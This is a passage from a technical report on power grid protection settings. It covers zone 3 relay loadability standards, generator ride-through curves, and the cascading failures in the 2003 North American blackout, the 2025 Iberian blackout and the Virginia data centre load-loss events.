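| Terminals checked | 10,914 | 11,499 |
| Did not meet the criteria | 2,182 (20%) | 2,530 (22%) |
| Needed correction | 1,885 | 2,293 |
| Corrected by changing settings | 1,520 | 1,926 |
| Corrected by new or additional equipment | 287 | 263 |
| Corrected by disabling the function | 65 | 77 |

Some corrections in the second review were still in progress when NERC published these figures. Most of the remaining terminals that did not meet the criteria had received exceptions or were awaiting a decision.

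Twenty-two percent is a high proportion of terminals to fail the criteria, but the criteria were new, and many of these relays would have caused trouble only in a severe emergency. The figure is also approximate because it relies on owners' own reports. Three companies did not submit the second review, and another reported that 620 terminals failed the criteria but that it had checked none.

Four-fifths of the zone 3 corrections needed only a change of settings. Substations often already had the equipment to avoid these trips, but for years no one had compared its settings with the loads that an emergency could bring. NERC told FERC that the two programmes took more than three years and close to 150,000 hours of work. The reviews cost almost $18 million, and replacing or adding equipment cost about $65 million more.

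In 2010 FERC made the margin compulsory by approving PRC-023, a standard on loadability, which is how much load a line can carry without its relays tripping. The standard gives owners thirteen ways to set a relay, to suit different kinds of line. Under the most general one, the relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating for a period of about four hours. Another uses 115% of the 15-minute rating. Owners have to check the setting at 85% of normal voltage with the current lagging the voltage by 30 degrees, so the test combines high current, low voltage and a large reactive flow, as on Sammis-Star.

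For a distance relay, the 150% rule limits the reach at 30 degrees to

Z = 0.85 × V / (1.5 × I),

where V is the normal voltage to ground and I is the line's rated current. If the invented 345-kilovolt line has a rating of 2,000 amperes, the limit is 56 ohms. Its zone 3 relay reaches 75 ohms at that angle and fails the test. After a correction to 56 ohms, the relay would no longer trip for the load of 2,600 amperes at 90% voltage, which gives 69 ohms.

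If the owner shrinks the circle, its reach in the direction of a fault falls from 150 ohms to 113. A fault at the far end of the neighbouring line is at 125 ohms, so the relay would no longer cover the last part of that line. Ontario Hydro accepted a similar loss of cover in 1965. WECC told FERC that modern digital relays can instead use other shapes, which cut off the part of the zone where heavy loads fall but keep the reach towards distant faults.

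When an owner cannot find a setting that both protects the line and allows the desired load, PRC-023 requires the owner to include the relay's limit in working out the line's official rating. The limit is taken as 87% of the current that would trip the relay under the test conditions. The owner must also get the organisations that plan and operate the grid to agree to the resulting capability. This addresses one of the failures of 1965, when the operators did not know the relays' limit.

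The margin still depends on the accuracy of the line's rating. In 2003 FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes (a unit that combines real and reactive power) for the Sammis-Star line, while its neighbours and the regional coordinators used 1,076. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force could not establish when or why the ratings had diverged. A relay set from FirstEnergy's figure would have allowed 22% more current than one set from the lower figure.

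FERC and the industry also disagreed about which lines to include. PRC-023 applied to all lines of 200 kilovolts and above, but only to those between 100 and 200 kilovolts that planners had designated as critical. FERC had proposed including all of the lower-voltage lines unless an owner could justify an exception. NERC estimated that this would require checking about 53,000 terminals, compared with about 2,400 under its own approach, and spending about $590 million on corrections over five to ten years. FERC dropped this proposal but ordered NERC to develop a uniform test for identifying critical lines. The compromise saves much work, but it depends on planners recognising in advance which lower-voltage lines could spread a failure, and some of the lines that tripped on zone 3 in 2003 were 138-kilovolt lines.

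### Whether to abolish zone 3

According to the Task Force, many regions of the United States and Canada had stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above before 2003 because heavy loads could trip them. There is a good case for this, since duplicate fast relays and local backup clear a fault sooner than a remote relay and usually disconnect less of the grid. With them in place, zone 3 is useful only when all the local protection fails, but it can trip a healthy line whenever load is high and voltage is low, which is when losing a line is most dangerous to the grid.

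Horowitz and Phadke reexamined zone 3 in *Third zone revisited* (2006), after it had become known as a contributor to cascades. They set out to describe when it is properly used and when owners can remove it without making the grid less reliable. Suwannakarn and Hoonchareon cite them for the view that zone 3 remains essential as remote backup and that owners could not abandon it altogether.

The strength of this defence depends on how completely local protection can fail. In the 2008 Florida blackout, both levels of local protection were disabled, so only remote relays could clear the short circuit. Duplicate relays in the same substation help little if they share a battery or if one person can switch both off.

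In 2009 FERC proposed a maximum reach for zone 3 relays, and for zone 2 relays doing the same job, as a compromise between keeping zone 3 as it was and removing it. The industry objected that a fixed limit would not suit every line. American Transmission Company, a grid owner, pointed out that a reach of several times a line's impedance is harmless on a short line but can restrict the load on a long one. NERC and others warned that less backup would leave more faults uncleared. PSEG, a New Jersey utility group, feared having to replace zone 3 with expensive schemes that rely on communication between substations, but supported limits on truly critical circuits.

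FERC dropped the idea in 2010. It accepted that PRC-023 already limited reach in the direction of load, which was the reach that mattered. It also agreed with EEI that if a remote relay cannot both meet the standard and cover for a failed breaker, the owner must install local breaker-failure protection. This seems the better rule because it restricts unwanted trips directly and lets owners choose how to provide backup. In the zone 3 review, owners had disabled the function at only 65 of the 1,885 terminals that needed correction, which suggests most owners still wanted it.

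Experience is an incomplete guide to this choice. Investigators study blackouts closely, so they have a good record of zone 3 relays that tripped needlessly. The relays' benefits are harder to see, because when one clears a fault after other equipment has failed, there may be no blackout to investigate.

### Power swings

PRC-023 addresses steady loads such as the one on Sammis-Star, but it does not directly address power swings, which affected many of the later trips. A swing is stable if the generators stay in step with one another and unstable if they don't. Both kinds can bring a distance relay's reading into one of its zones.

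A relay can distinguish a swing from a fault by measuring how fast its reading changes. A fault changes the reading almost instantly, while a swing changes it more gradually, so the relay can block the trip if the change is slow. A differential relay instead compares the current at the two ends of the line, which is nearly the same during a load or a swing but differs when there is a fault between them. This method requires a communication link and provides no backup for the next line.

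FERC considered requiring owners to phase out relays that cannot distinguish faults from stable swings. NERC replied that relays immune to all swings would also fail to trip for unstable ones, and asked for time to study the matter separately. Exelon, a large utility, said the traditional circular zones had worked reliably for many years. NERC's *Relay Performance During Stable Power Swings* (2014), a draft of a companion standard called PRC-026, aims to prevent relays from tripping in response to stable swings when there is no fault.

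Tripping the lines between two regions may be the right response to an unstable power swing, in which their generators have lost step, because keeping the regions connected can damage equipment and spread the disturbance. On 14 August 2003, the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York had no faults, but they opened because of a power swing that was part of the instability breaking up the Northeast grid. If their relays had ignored every swing, New York would have stayed connected to Pennsylvania for longer, and Pennsylvania might have lost power too.

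## Matching power plants' trip settings to the needs of the grid

Most of a power plant's relays protect the plant from the grid. They trip when the voltage, frequency or current at the plant reaches a level that could damage the generator, the turbine or nearby equipment. The owner has good reason to set these relays to trip early, because a needless trip costs a few hours of sales, while a broken turbine can take months to repair. The owner also rarely pays for a blackout that an early trip helped to cause.

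The grid needs plants to trip late. When frequency is low, generation is already short, so every plant that trips makes the shortage worse for the rest. Tripping on abnormal voltage also makes the voltage worse if the plant was helping to keep it within its band. In 1965, the plants around Niagara shut down one after another to protect their equipment, which turned a surplus of generation into a shortage.

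### Ride-through curves

Ride-through means staying connected during a short disturbance. Grid rules use a ride-through curve, a graph of voltage or frequency against time, to specify how much ride-through a plant's owner must provide. The plant must stay connected indefinitely while voltage or frequency is close to normal, but the further it is from normal, the sooner the plant may trip. The table gives the voltage curve from PRC-024, the North American standard for generator relay settings.

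| Voltage, as a share of normal | Earliest permitted trip |
|---|---|
| 120% or more | At once |
| 117.5% or more | 0.2 seconds |
| 115% or more | 0.5 seconds |
| 110% or more | 1 second |
| Between 90% and 110% | None permitted |
| Below 90% | 3 seconds |
| Below 75% | 2 seconds |
| Below 65% | 0.3 seconds |
| Below 45% | 0.15 seconds |

The last row allows for short circuits. A fault near a plant can pull its voltage almost to zero until the breakers open, which takes about 0.07 seconds with fast protection. A plant that tripped instantly on low voltage would disconnect whenever lightning struck a nearby line.

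To choose a setting, an engineer can plot the machine's damage limits on the same graph as the grid's curve. The relay has to trip outside that curve but before the machine is damaged. If a transformer can withstand 118% of its normal voltage for two seconds, a relay that trips at that level after one second meets both requirements. If it can withstand that voltage for only a tenth of a second, no setting meets both, and the owner needs different equipment or an exemption.

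For frequency, the curve for the eastern North American grid follows a formula. Between 57.8 and 59.5 cycles a second, a plant has to stay connected for at least

t = 10^(1.7373 × f − 100.116) seconds,

where f is the frequency. That gives about 13 minutes at 59.3 cycles, four minutes at 59 and only 4.4 seconds at 58. Automatic load shedding generally starts at 59.3, so the curve keeps plants running while relays disconnect customers to restore the balance.

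The owner may trip the plant when conditions go beyond the curve, but does not have to. An owner who sets every relay exactly on the curve complies with the rule but gives up any extra tolerance the machine has. If many owners do this, their plants will trip at the same moment.

### The generators lost in 2003

North America had no continent-wide ride-through rule when the blackout of 14 August 2003 happened. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that at least 265 power plants, with more than 508 generating units, shut down in the blackout. They included 101 hydroelectric plants, 70 plants with combustion turbines, 66 conventional steam plants and 10 nuclear plants. Most of the units had no internal problem and tripped because of conditions on the grid.

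Twenty-nine generating units tripped between the loss of the Sammis-Star line at 4:05:57 p.m. and the separation of northern Ohio from Pennsylvania at 4:10:38.6. Another 50 tripped in the next seven seconds, as the Northeast split from the rest of the eastern grid. The remaining 431 tripped after that, inside the electrical islands formed by the breakup.

The first 79 units had therefore tripped before New York and New Jersey began automatic load shedding at 4:10:48. Load shedding at low frequency is meant to reduce demand to match the generation left in an island, and it works only if that generation stays connected. Many of the later units had settings that nobody had coordinated with load shedding, so they tripped while relays were disconnecting customers, which undid part of the benefit. Even a well-chosen frequency limit needs a time delay, because the frequency keeps falling for several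 cycles after a block of customers is disconnected.

The Task Force asked owners why their units had tripped. The reasons they gave overlap with control system failures and operator actions, so they do not add up to a full count.

| Reported reason | Units |
|---|---|
| Low frequency | 10% of those reporting |
| Low voltage | 6% of those reporting |
| Excessive current | 18 |
| Over-excitation | 17 |
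| Loss of a line or other connection, including supply to the plant's own equipment | At least 17 |
| Loss of fuel supply in gas turbines | 16 |
| Under-excitation | 14 |

Some of the low-voltage relays were set to trip at 90% of normal voltage or even higher. The Task Force doubted that combustion turbines needed this protection, since low voltage alone does not necessarily endanger a generator. The motors in the plant are more vulnerable, but their starters don't drop out until voltage falls to about 75%, and the motors don't stall until about 70%. The Task Force concluded that any low-voltage trip setting should be no higher than 80%.

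Over-excitation relays caused a less obvious problem because they can trip a generator when the frequency falls, even if the voltage has barely changed. These relays protect the generator's iron core, which overheats when magnetic flux is too high. The flux depends on voltage divided by frequency, so the relays measure that ratio. At 105% of normal voltage, a fall from 60 to 58 cycles a second raises it to about 109% of normal. In an island short of power, a trip like this removes generation just as load shedding is starting to restore the balance.

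One large unit almost stayed online. Its controls repeatedly closed and reopened the turbine's valves as the frequency swung, until the hydraulic pressure fell below its limit and the plant shut down, 70 seconds after the first disturbance. A similar loss of hydraulic pressure had stopped generators at Beck in 1965.

The Task Force judged that unjustified trips and poor coordination with load shedding had helped to bring down the islands in Ontario and New York. It is harder to say how many units better settings would have saved, because the Task Force got no useful information about why 40 per cent of the generators had tripped, and the power swings were so large that stabilising the islands would have been difficult even with demand and generation in balance. It advised setting protection tight enough to keep the unit safe but loose enough to keep it connected for as long as possible, which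 a ride-through curve expresses in numbers.

### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout began with voltage that was too high. At midday Spain was exporting about 5,000 megawatts, and solar and wind plants in the southwest were producing heavily. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the final report by ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts, describes two episodes of oscillation in the half hour before the collapse. From 12:03 to 12:08, power and voltage swung 0.63 times a second, which the panel traced to power electronics in part of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against each other about once every five seconds.

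The Spanish and French grid operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines in Spain. This also left less power on each line, which raised the voltage. At 12:32, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network was still below 420 kilovolts, within the ordinary European range.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 MW |
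| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of wind and solar |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar trips near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW of wind and solar trips in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips |

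The three groups of trips add up to 2,010 megawatts. Published totals of more than 2,500 megawatts also include a 500-megawatt drop in output from plants that were still connected. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the blackout was complete at 12:33:29, when Spain had lost all 25,638 megawatts of its demand and Portugal all 5,900.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed in both countries but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage. The rest of continental Europe kept power, apart from a small area of southwest France. Relays on the French border helped by disconnecting the two sides once they had lost synchronism.

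### Why each trip raised the voltage

Before 12:32, many of the Spanish plants were absorbing reactive power, which holds voltage down. Most renewable plants did this at a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed stayed proportional to the useful power they produced. At a power factor of 0.98, the proportion is about 20%. If such plants cut their output by 500 megawatts, they also stop absorbing about 100 megavars of reactive power. The voltage then rises, and their controls do not respond to the rise.

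A plant that trips stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage at neighbouring plants rises. One of them then reaches its own trip level, and the process repeats. The loss of generation also changed the flows between regions and left some lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage further.

Whether such a sequence stops depends on how far the voltage is below the next plant's trip setting. Suppose four plants each absorb 100 megavars, losing any one raises the local voltage by 4 kilovolts, and their relays trip at 433, 435, 438 and 440 kilovolts.

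| Plants lost | Voltage if it starts at 433 kV | Voltage if it starts at 418 kV |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 433 kV, and the first relay trips | 418 kV |
| 1 | 437 kV, and the second trips | 422 kV |
| 2 | 441 kV, and the last two trip | 426 kV |
| 4 | 449 kV | 434 kV |

In the left-hand column, the first trip brings down all four plants. In the right-hand column, no relay should trip. Even if one plant drops out because of a bad setting, the voltage reaches only 422 kilovolts and the other three stay connected. Adding a delay to the relays would help if the voltage came back down in time, but in the left-hand column the voltage would not come down unless other equipment started absorbing reactive power.

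In Spain, too little equipment adjusted reactive power as the grid needed. Power Magazine reports that several large conventional generators required to do so met the required value less than 75% of the time. The rules did not specify how fast they had to respond, and they faced no penalty for missing the target. Operators had to manually switch the grid's own reactors, which absorb reactive power, and did not have time to do it.

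The panel's simulations support this explanation, indicating that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. More inertia, the kinetic energy in spinning machines that slows changes in frequency, would not have kept Iberia synchronised with the rest of Europe. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), by a British energy research centre, also rejects the popular view that too much renewable energy or too little inertia caused the collapse. Solar and wind plants made up most of what tripped, but regulations required them to run at a fixed power factor. Under different rules, they could have helped hold the voltage down.

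### A margin of five kilovolts or none

The upper voltage limit on Portugal's 400-kilovolt network is 420 kilovolts, while a 1998 operating procedure in Spain allowed up to 435. ENTSO-E's briefing *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) notes that Spain's regulator, the CNMC, had confirmed that such values could occasionally occur.

Spanish plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they had entered service. The grid's permitted maximum was also 435 kilovolts, so older plants were allowed to disconnect as soon as the grid reached it. Newer plants had a margin of 5 kilovolts, or a little over 1%. If the maximum had been 420 kilovolts, the margins would have been 15 kilovolts for older plants and 20 for newer ones.

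This overlap does not explain the first trips, because the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network was well below 435 kilovolts shortly before them. They happened partly because of where the relays measured voltage. Many renewable plants in Spain connect to the transmission grid through a shared substation owned by a third party, where a transformer raises their voltage from 220 kilovolts to 400. EPRI, an American research institute, found in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) that fast changes on the 400-kilovolt side had produced excessive voltage on the 220-kilovolt side and tripped the protection.

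The legal requirement applies at the plant's connection to the grid, but a relay behind a transformer measures the voltage on the transformer's lower-voltage side. For example, a transformer might deliver 242 kilovolts, or 110% of 220, when the grid side is at 425. A relay set at 110% on the lower-voltage side would then disconnect every plant behind it while the grid is still 10 kilovolts below the level at which any of them is allowed to disconnect. The owner may believe the setting complies because the percentage looks right.

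Overvoltage protection near Granada tripped a single transformer shared by wind, photovoltaic and solar thermal plants, disconnecting 355 megawatts of generation. Those plants had been absorbing reactive power, and the grid lost that absorption too. Much larger losses followed near Badajoz nineteen seconds later.

Other settings broke the rules more clearly. The panel found overvoltage relays with limits below the required level, and some that tripped instantly, so they could not ride out a brief spike. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel counted at least ten disconnections that did not meet the requirements, and that it could not establish the cause of most of the trips in the final group. According to pv magazine, some owners had no fault records to provide.

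Correct settings would probably have kept some plants connected through the first minute, when the voltage on the 400-kilovolt network was still within limits, but whether they would have changed the outcome much is uncertain. Once the voltage had passed 435 kilovolts, an older plant could trip without breaking any rule. The non-compliant settings may have started the cascade, which the thin margin then allowed to continue among compliant plants.

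In the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, the height of the voltage mattered more than its duration. *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026) reproduces a passage from the final report stating that the voltage stayed above 110% of normal for 16 seconds. Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents records a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so by that measure Spain had no voltage violation that day, even though high voltage caused the blackout.

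### Solar panels that operators could not see

Rooftop solar systems also have trip settings, built into the inverters that convert their output to alternating current. When these systems disconnect, grid operators see the lost output as a rise in demand. In the minute before the first large trip, the net demand of Spain's local distribution networks rose by about 317 megawatts, which the panel attributed partly to small systems disconnecting because of high voltage.

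Neither the transmission operator nor the local network companies had output data for units under one megawatt. The evidence comes from aggregate figures volunteered by two inverter manufacturers, which showed small systems tripping as the transmission voltage rose. These figures are only a partial sample, and the national total is an estimate. The mechanism is still worrying, because local voltage can reach an inverter's limit while the transmission grid is within its own limit. The settings of these small units are also hard to correct afterwards, because there are so many units and each has a different owner.

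### Red Eléctrica and the generating companies

Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, blames the plants in *The SO presents its report* (2025), published seven weeks after the blackout. The company says the first disconnections were incorrect because the voltage had not reached the range in which the rules permitted them. It adds that the conventional plants responsible for controlling voltage did not absorb the reactive power they should have. The company had planned the day assuming that every plant would meet its obligations. It says its own reactors worked correctly, but such fixed equipment could not replace the continuous control the plants were required to provide.

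When the European panel reported in March 2026, Red Eléctrica (2026) announced that it "did not fail" and that the findings confirmed its account.

The large generating companies blame Red Eléctrica for the blackout. Marina Serrano, the president of their association, Aelec, told a committee of Spain's Congress in June 2026 that the operator had run the grid that day with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation, which comes from conventional spinning machines that can control voltage. She also said that the operator had failed to correct a structural weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings (Bolsamania, *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón*, 2026).

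EPRI's review partly supports this argument. It found that overvoltage had often disconnected generators and customers in Spain before April 2025, and that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of the year. One generator had become unavailable the night before, and nobody had replaced it. Iberdrola and Endesa, two of the companies under suspicion, paid for the review, which says it does not assign blame. The European panel was not fully independent either. Experts from two unaffected grid operators led it, but ENTSO-E's list of panel members includes people from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator.

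The two accounts are more compatible than the companies suggest. An operator can schedule too few machines for a day with little margin, and those machines can also fail to perform as required. Planning on full compliance was risky if earlier overvoltage trips had already given reason to doubt it. But a shortage of conventional plants does not make it acceptable for a relay to trip below its legal limit.

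The panel declined to judge between Red Eléctrica and the generators. Its briefing states that the report is "not intended to allocate or imply any liability", and leaves that to the national authorities. Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, called it "an expert analysis, not an attribution of liability" in ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. The report therefore cannot establish whether either side was liable. The causes it lists include slow manual reactors, Spain's wide voltage range and the plants' failings.

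On 3 December 2026, El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reported that the CNMC, the regulator responsible for deciding on penalties, had calculated its first fines and had opened cases for very serious infringements only against Redeia (Red Eléctrica's parent), Iberdrola and a company called ANAT. The first fines are for minor infringements and are capped at 600,000 euros, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). In October, Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026) reported that about fifty cases were due to close in March 2027, with Red Eléctrica's left until last.

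### South Australia, September 2016

A ride-through curve usually describes one disturbance, but a storm can cause several. On 28 September 2016, tornadoes damaged three major transmission lines in South Australia, and the resulting faults made the voltage dip six times in about two minutes. The state's wind farms rode through the first few dips, but then nine of them disconnected turbines or cut their output, removing 456 megawatts of generation in less than seven seconds.

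To protect the turbines from repeated stress, their controls were set to stop riding through disturbances after a preset number within a short period. The Australian Energy Market Operator, which ran the grid, did not know about this limit, and the computer models that the owners had supplied left it out. Power flow from the neighbouring state of Victoria rose suddenly to replace the lost generation and overloaded the connection, which tripped. All of South Australia, about 850,000 customers, lost power.

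The grid operator's later modelling indicated that South Australia would have stayed connected to Victoria if the wind farms had kept running. Their owners changed the trip settings soon afterwards, mostly without new equipment. Australia also rewrote its connection rules to cover repeated disturbances. The stricter of its two standards for new plants requires them to ride through up to 15 disturbances in five minutes.

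### Current rules in North America and Europe

PRC-024, the source of the North American curves above, governs relay settings, so a plant can comply with it and still drop out for another reason, such as a control system that reacts badly to a voltage dip. In August 2016 a wildfire in California caused a series of faults, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar generation dropped out. Some inverters calculated a falsely low frequency from a distorted waveform and tripped at once. Others stayed connected but stopped supplying current while the voltage was low.

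NERC responded with a separate standard, PRC-029, for solar plants, batteries and most modern wind farms. It covers what the plant does in an actual disturbance, so correct relay settings alone are not enough to comply. The plant has to stay connected and keep exchanging current with the grid for the specified times. FERC approved the standard in July 2025, and it took effect about a year later. Owners of existing plants can obtain exemptions if the hardware cannot meet the ride-through curves. NERC's standards do not cover rooftop solar. States and utilities set those requirements, often by adopting a standard from the engineering body IEEE that has included ride-through since 2018.

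The European Union's connection code, Regulation 2016/631, applies mainly to newer plants. On the continental grid, they must be able to run indefinitely between 49 and 51 cycles a second, and for at least 30 minutes down to 47.5. The largest plants, connected at 400 kilovolts, must stay connected indefinitely up to 420 kilovolts, and for 20 to 60 minutes between 420 and 440, with the grid operator choosing the exact time. The code also lets Spain require unlimited operation up to 435 kilovolts, which matches the country's wider operating range. Plants must also stay connected through the voltage dip caused by a short circuit, except for the smallest class, which includes rooftop solar.

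To address these gaps, the panel recommends that Spain keep its 400-kilovolt network between 380 and 420 kilovolts, as its neighbours do, and that small solar units stay connected when voltage is high. It also recommends that generators adjust reactive power in response to voltage wherever possible. Spain has begun to do this. A rule allowing renewable plants to help control voltage came fully into force on 17 March 2026, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026) reports that plants with a combined capacity of 12,500 megawatts, including 4,500 megawatts of renewables, had joined the new service by April.

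The panel cannot enforce any of these recommendations. The cheapest may be for grid operators to investigate every unexpected generator trip, including those on ordinary days when nothing else goes wrong. If a plant disconnects at 425 kilovolts on such a day, the trip causes no blackout but reveals a bad setting in time to correct it.

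## Data centres that disconnect themselves

Some large customers also have controls that disconnect them from the grid when its voltage is abnormal. Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, according to Utility Dive. Three times since July 2024, many of them have suddenly switched to their own power supplies at the same time. No blackout followed, but the demand lost to the grid grew from about 1,500 megawatts in 2024 to about 3,800 in 2026.

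### From the grid to batteries and diesel generators

Computers can fail if they lose power for even a few hundredths of a second. A data centre therefore feeds them through an uninterruptible power supply, or UPS, which monitors the incoming voltage and switches the computers to a battery when the voltage goes outside an acceptable range. The battery only has to last through a brief disturbance or, in a longer outage, until a diesel generator starts.

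NERC's *Incident Review* of the 2024 event describes how the different designs return to the grid. Battery systems normally transfer the load back once the voltage recovers, usually within milliseconds. A rotary UPS uses a flywheel instead of a battery and starts a diesel engine before the flywheel runs down. Someone then usually has to transfer the load back by hand.

Some sites also have a disturbance counter. If the voltage is disturbed a set number of times within a set period, typically three times in one minute, the counter moves the site to backup power and keeps it there until staff reconnect it. Sites probably use a counter because repeated dips can be the start of a long outage, and each dip takes some charge from the batteries. Wind farms in South Australia had a similar limit before the 2016 blackout.

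All this makes sense for a single site. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon Web Services engineer writing in a personal capacity, argues in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that a site loses nothing by transferring to battery, whereas "a dropped rack costs everything". The cooling equipment is also sensitive to voltage. Bauer's NERC presentation *Data Center Event* (2025) reports that the industry's Data Center Coalition told NERC that cooling is critical after a disturbance.

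One site disconnecting makes little difference to the grid, but a short circuit lowers the voltage over a wide area at the same instant, so all the sites there with similar settings disconnect together. Savalia adds that companies copied the same designs from campus to campus, which made their responses more alike. Losing so much demand at once raises the grid's frequency and voltage. NERC points out that planners have long prepared for the sudden loss of a large amount of generation, but not for an equally sudden loss of demand.

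### Three dips in a minute: 10 July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrestor, which diverts surges to the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit. Relays cleared it in 42 milliseconds.

The breakers then closed again automatically. Utilities use automatic reclosing because many faults on overhead lines, such as those from lightning, are brief, and the line can go straight back into service. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again before the relays reopen the breakers. The controls on this line made three attempts, staggered between the two ends, so the area had six dips in 82 seconds. Each lasted no more than 66 milliseconds, and the voltage fell to between 25 and 40% of normal.

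At the third dip, about 16 seconds after the first, some 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid and did not return for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to the reclosing sequence combined with the disturbance counters. In total, about 1,500 megawatts disconnected, all of it data centre demand that the utility's equipment had not cut off. Bauer counts about 60 separate connections at 25 to 30 substations, with individual losses of 2 to 85 megawatts.

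The effect on the grid was mild. Frequency rose to 60.047 cycles a second and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks, which supply reactive power, to bring the voltage down.

Either side could have prevented most of this with a small change. By NERC's timings, no period of one minute contained more than four dips, so a counter that required five would not have reached its limit. Alternatively, the utility could have waited another 45 seconds before its second round of attempts, so that no minute contained more than two dips. The line would then have stayed out of service longer after some temporary faults. But an engineer would have needed to know the other side's settings to choose either number.

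A similar event on 17 February 2025 also removed about 1,500 megawatts, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. PJM runs the grid and wholesale power market in 13 states and the District of Columbia. Dominion is the utility whose zone includes northern Virginia, where all three events occurred.

### Two waves: 22 July 2026

At 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026, a conductor on another 230-kilovolt line pulled out of the metal sleeve that held it. Dominion's preliminary findings, reported in Wharton's *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), suggest that badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. Dominion planned to finish a formal analysis of the cause in September.

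The protection on the line worked correctly. A zone 1 relay tripped the near end and a zone 2 relay tripped the far end, clearing the fault within two or three cycles both initially and after every reclosing attempt. But the reclosing attempts followed almost exactly the same schedule as in 2024.

| | 10 July 2024, seconds after first fault | 22 July 2026, seconds after first fault |
|---|---|---|
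| Both ends reclose | 0.5 | About 1 or less |
| First end recloses again | 16 | 16 |
| Other end recloses again | 21 | 21 |
| First end's last attempt | 76 | 76 |
| Other end's last attempt | 82 | 81 |
| Main loss of demand | 16 | 24 |
| Second loss of demand | None reported | 91 |

Any counter still set to three disturbances in a minute would have reached its limit 16 seconds after the 2026 fault. Dominion logged the first loss, of 2,970 megawatts, eight seconds later. Slow measurements might explain that gap. Counters are therefore a plausible cause, but the preliminary findings do not mention them. PJM attributes the loss more generally to how the sites ride through abnormal voltage. The sites also returned within 30 minutes, much faster than in 2024, possibly because the controls were different or staff reconnected them sooner.

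In January 2025 NERC had advised utilities to consider sensitive customers when configuring automatic reclosing. Dominion may have done so and decided to keep its schedule, since quick reclosing benefits other customers. Even so, the schedule was still producing the same pattern of dips two years later in the area where it had already caused trouble.

PJM and Dominion attribute the second wave to high voltage caused by the first. When 2,970 megawatts of data centres disconnected, the voltage rose, and another 1,099 megawatts transferred to backup power. The sequence in Virginia stopped after these two steps. Spain's 2025 cascade worked in a similar way, but mainly power plants disconnected there.

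This explanation fits the physics, but the order of events is uncertain. PJM's figures show that demand had finished falling by 7:56:45, while Dominion's log puts the second wave at 7:57:40. The last two reclosing attempts came only 10 and 15 seconds before that logged time. Some of the sites in the second wave may therefore have disconnected because of the new voltage dips, and not only because of high voltage.

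The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, more than the total either organisation reports. Demand in Dominion's zone fell by 3,869 megawatts, from 17,448 to 13,579, and demand across PJM fell by 3,779. Neither organisation explains the difference. Some sites from the first wave may have reconnected before the second wave disconnected. Other customers' demand may also have risen in the meantime, partly because many ordinary appliances draw more power at a higher voltage. Dominion calls its figure approximate, and the readings may not have been taken at exactly the same times.

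Dominion reported that its zone lost 22% of its demand in about a minute. The frequency reached 60.092 cycles a second, far from the levels that endanger generators. Voltage was the more immediate concern. Generators near the data centres helped lower it by absorbing reactive power, which reached 266 megavars in one example from Dominion's findings. Between 7:57:40 and 7:59:55, three capacitor banks disconnected and two reactors came into service, which also lowered the voltage. PJM's operators reduced generation, and the imbalance was back within its permitted limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 minutes the standard allows.

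In August, PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines, reported that the grid had not experienced significant reliability impacts. In November, when PJM was asking for new rules, the site's *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) described the events as serious threats to the grid's reliability and safety. Both can be true, since the August report describes the outcome and the November one describes the risk. The individual peaks of the data centre districts in Loudoun and Prince William counties add up to more than 6,400 megawatts, so a larger loss was possible even without new sites.

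### Whether the sites leave too early

Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, said of the July 2026 event that the data centres "should not disconnect from the grid" after a fault that relays had cleared normally. Bernabeu considers them too sensitive to voltage and too quick to disconnect. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events* (2026) reports that David Souder, PJM's head of system operations, told another committee that "This type of operation is unsustainable".

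Savalia largely agrees about the effect on the grid but blames the lack of coordination among the sites' controls, and between those controls and the utility's reclosing, rather than any individual setting. Engineers designed the protection for the computers when data centres were too small to matter to the grid.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we consider when a site disconnects separately from when it reconnects. PJM's *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (September 2026) treats them separately. It gives a ride-through curve for customers, similar to those for power plants, and adds limits on how far a site may reduce the power it takes from the grid.

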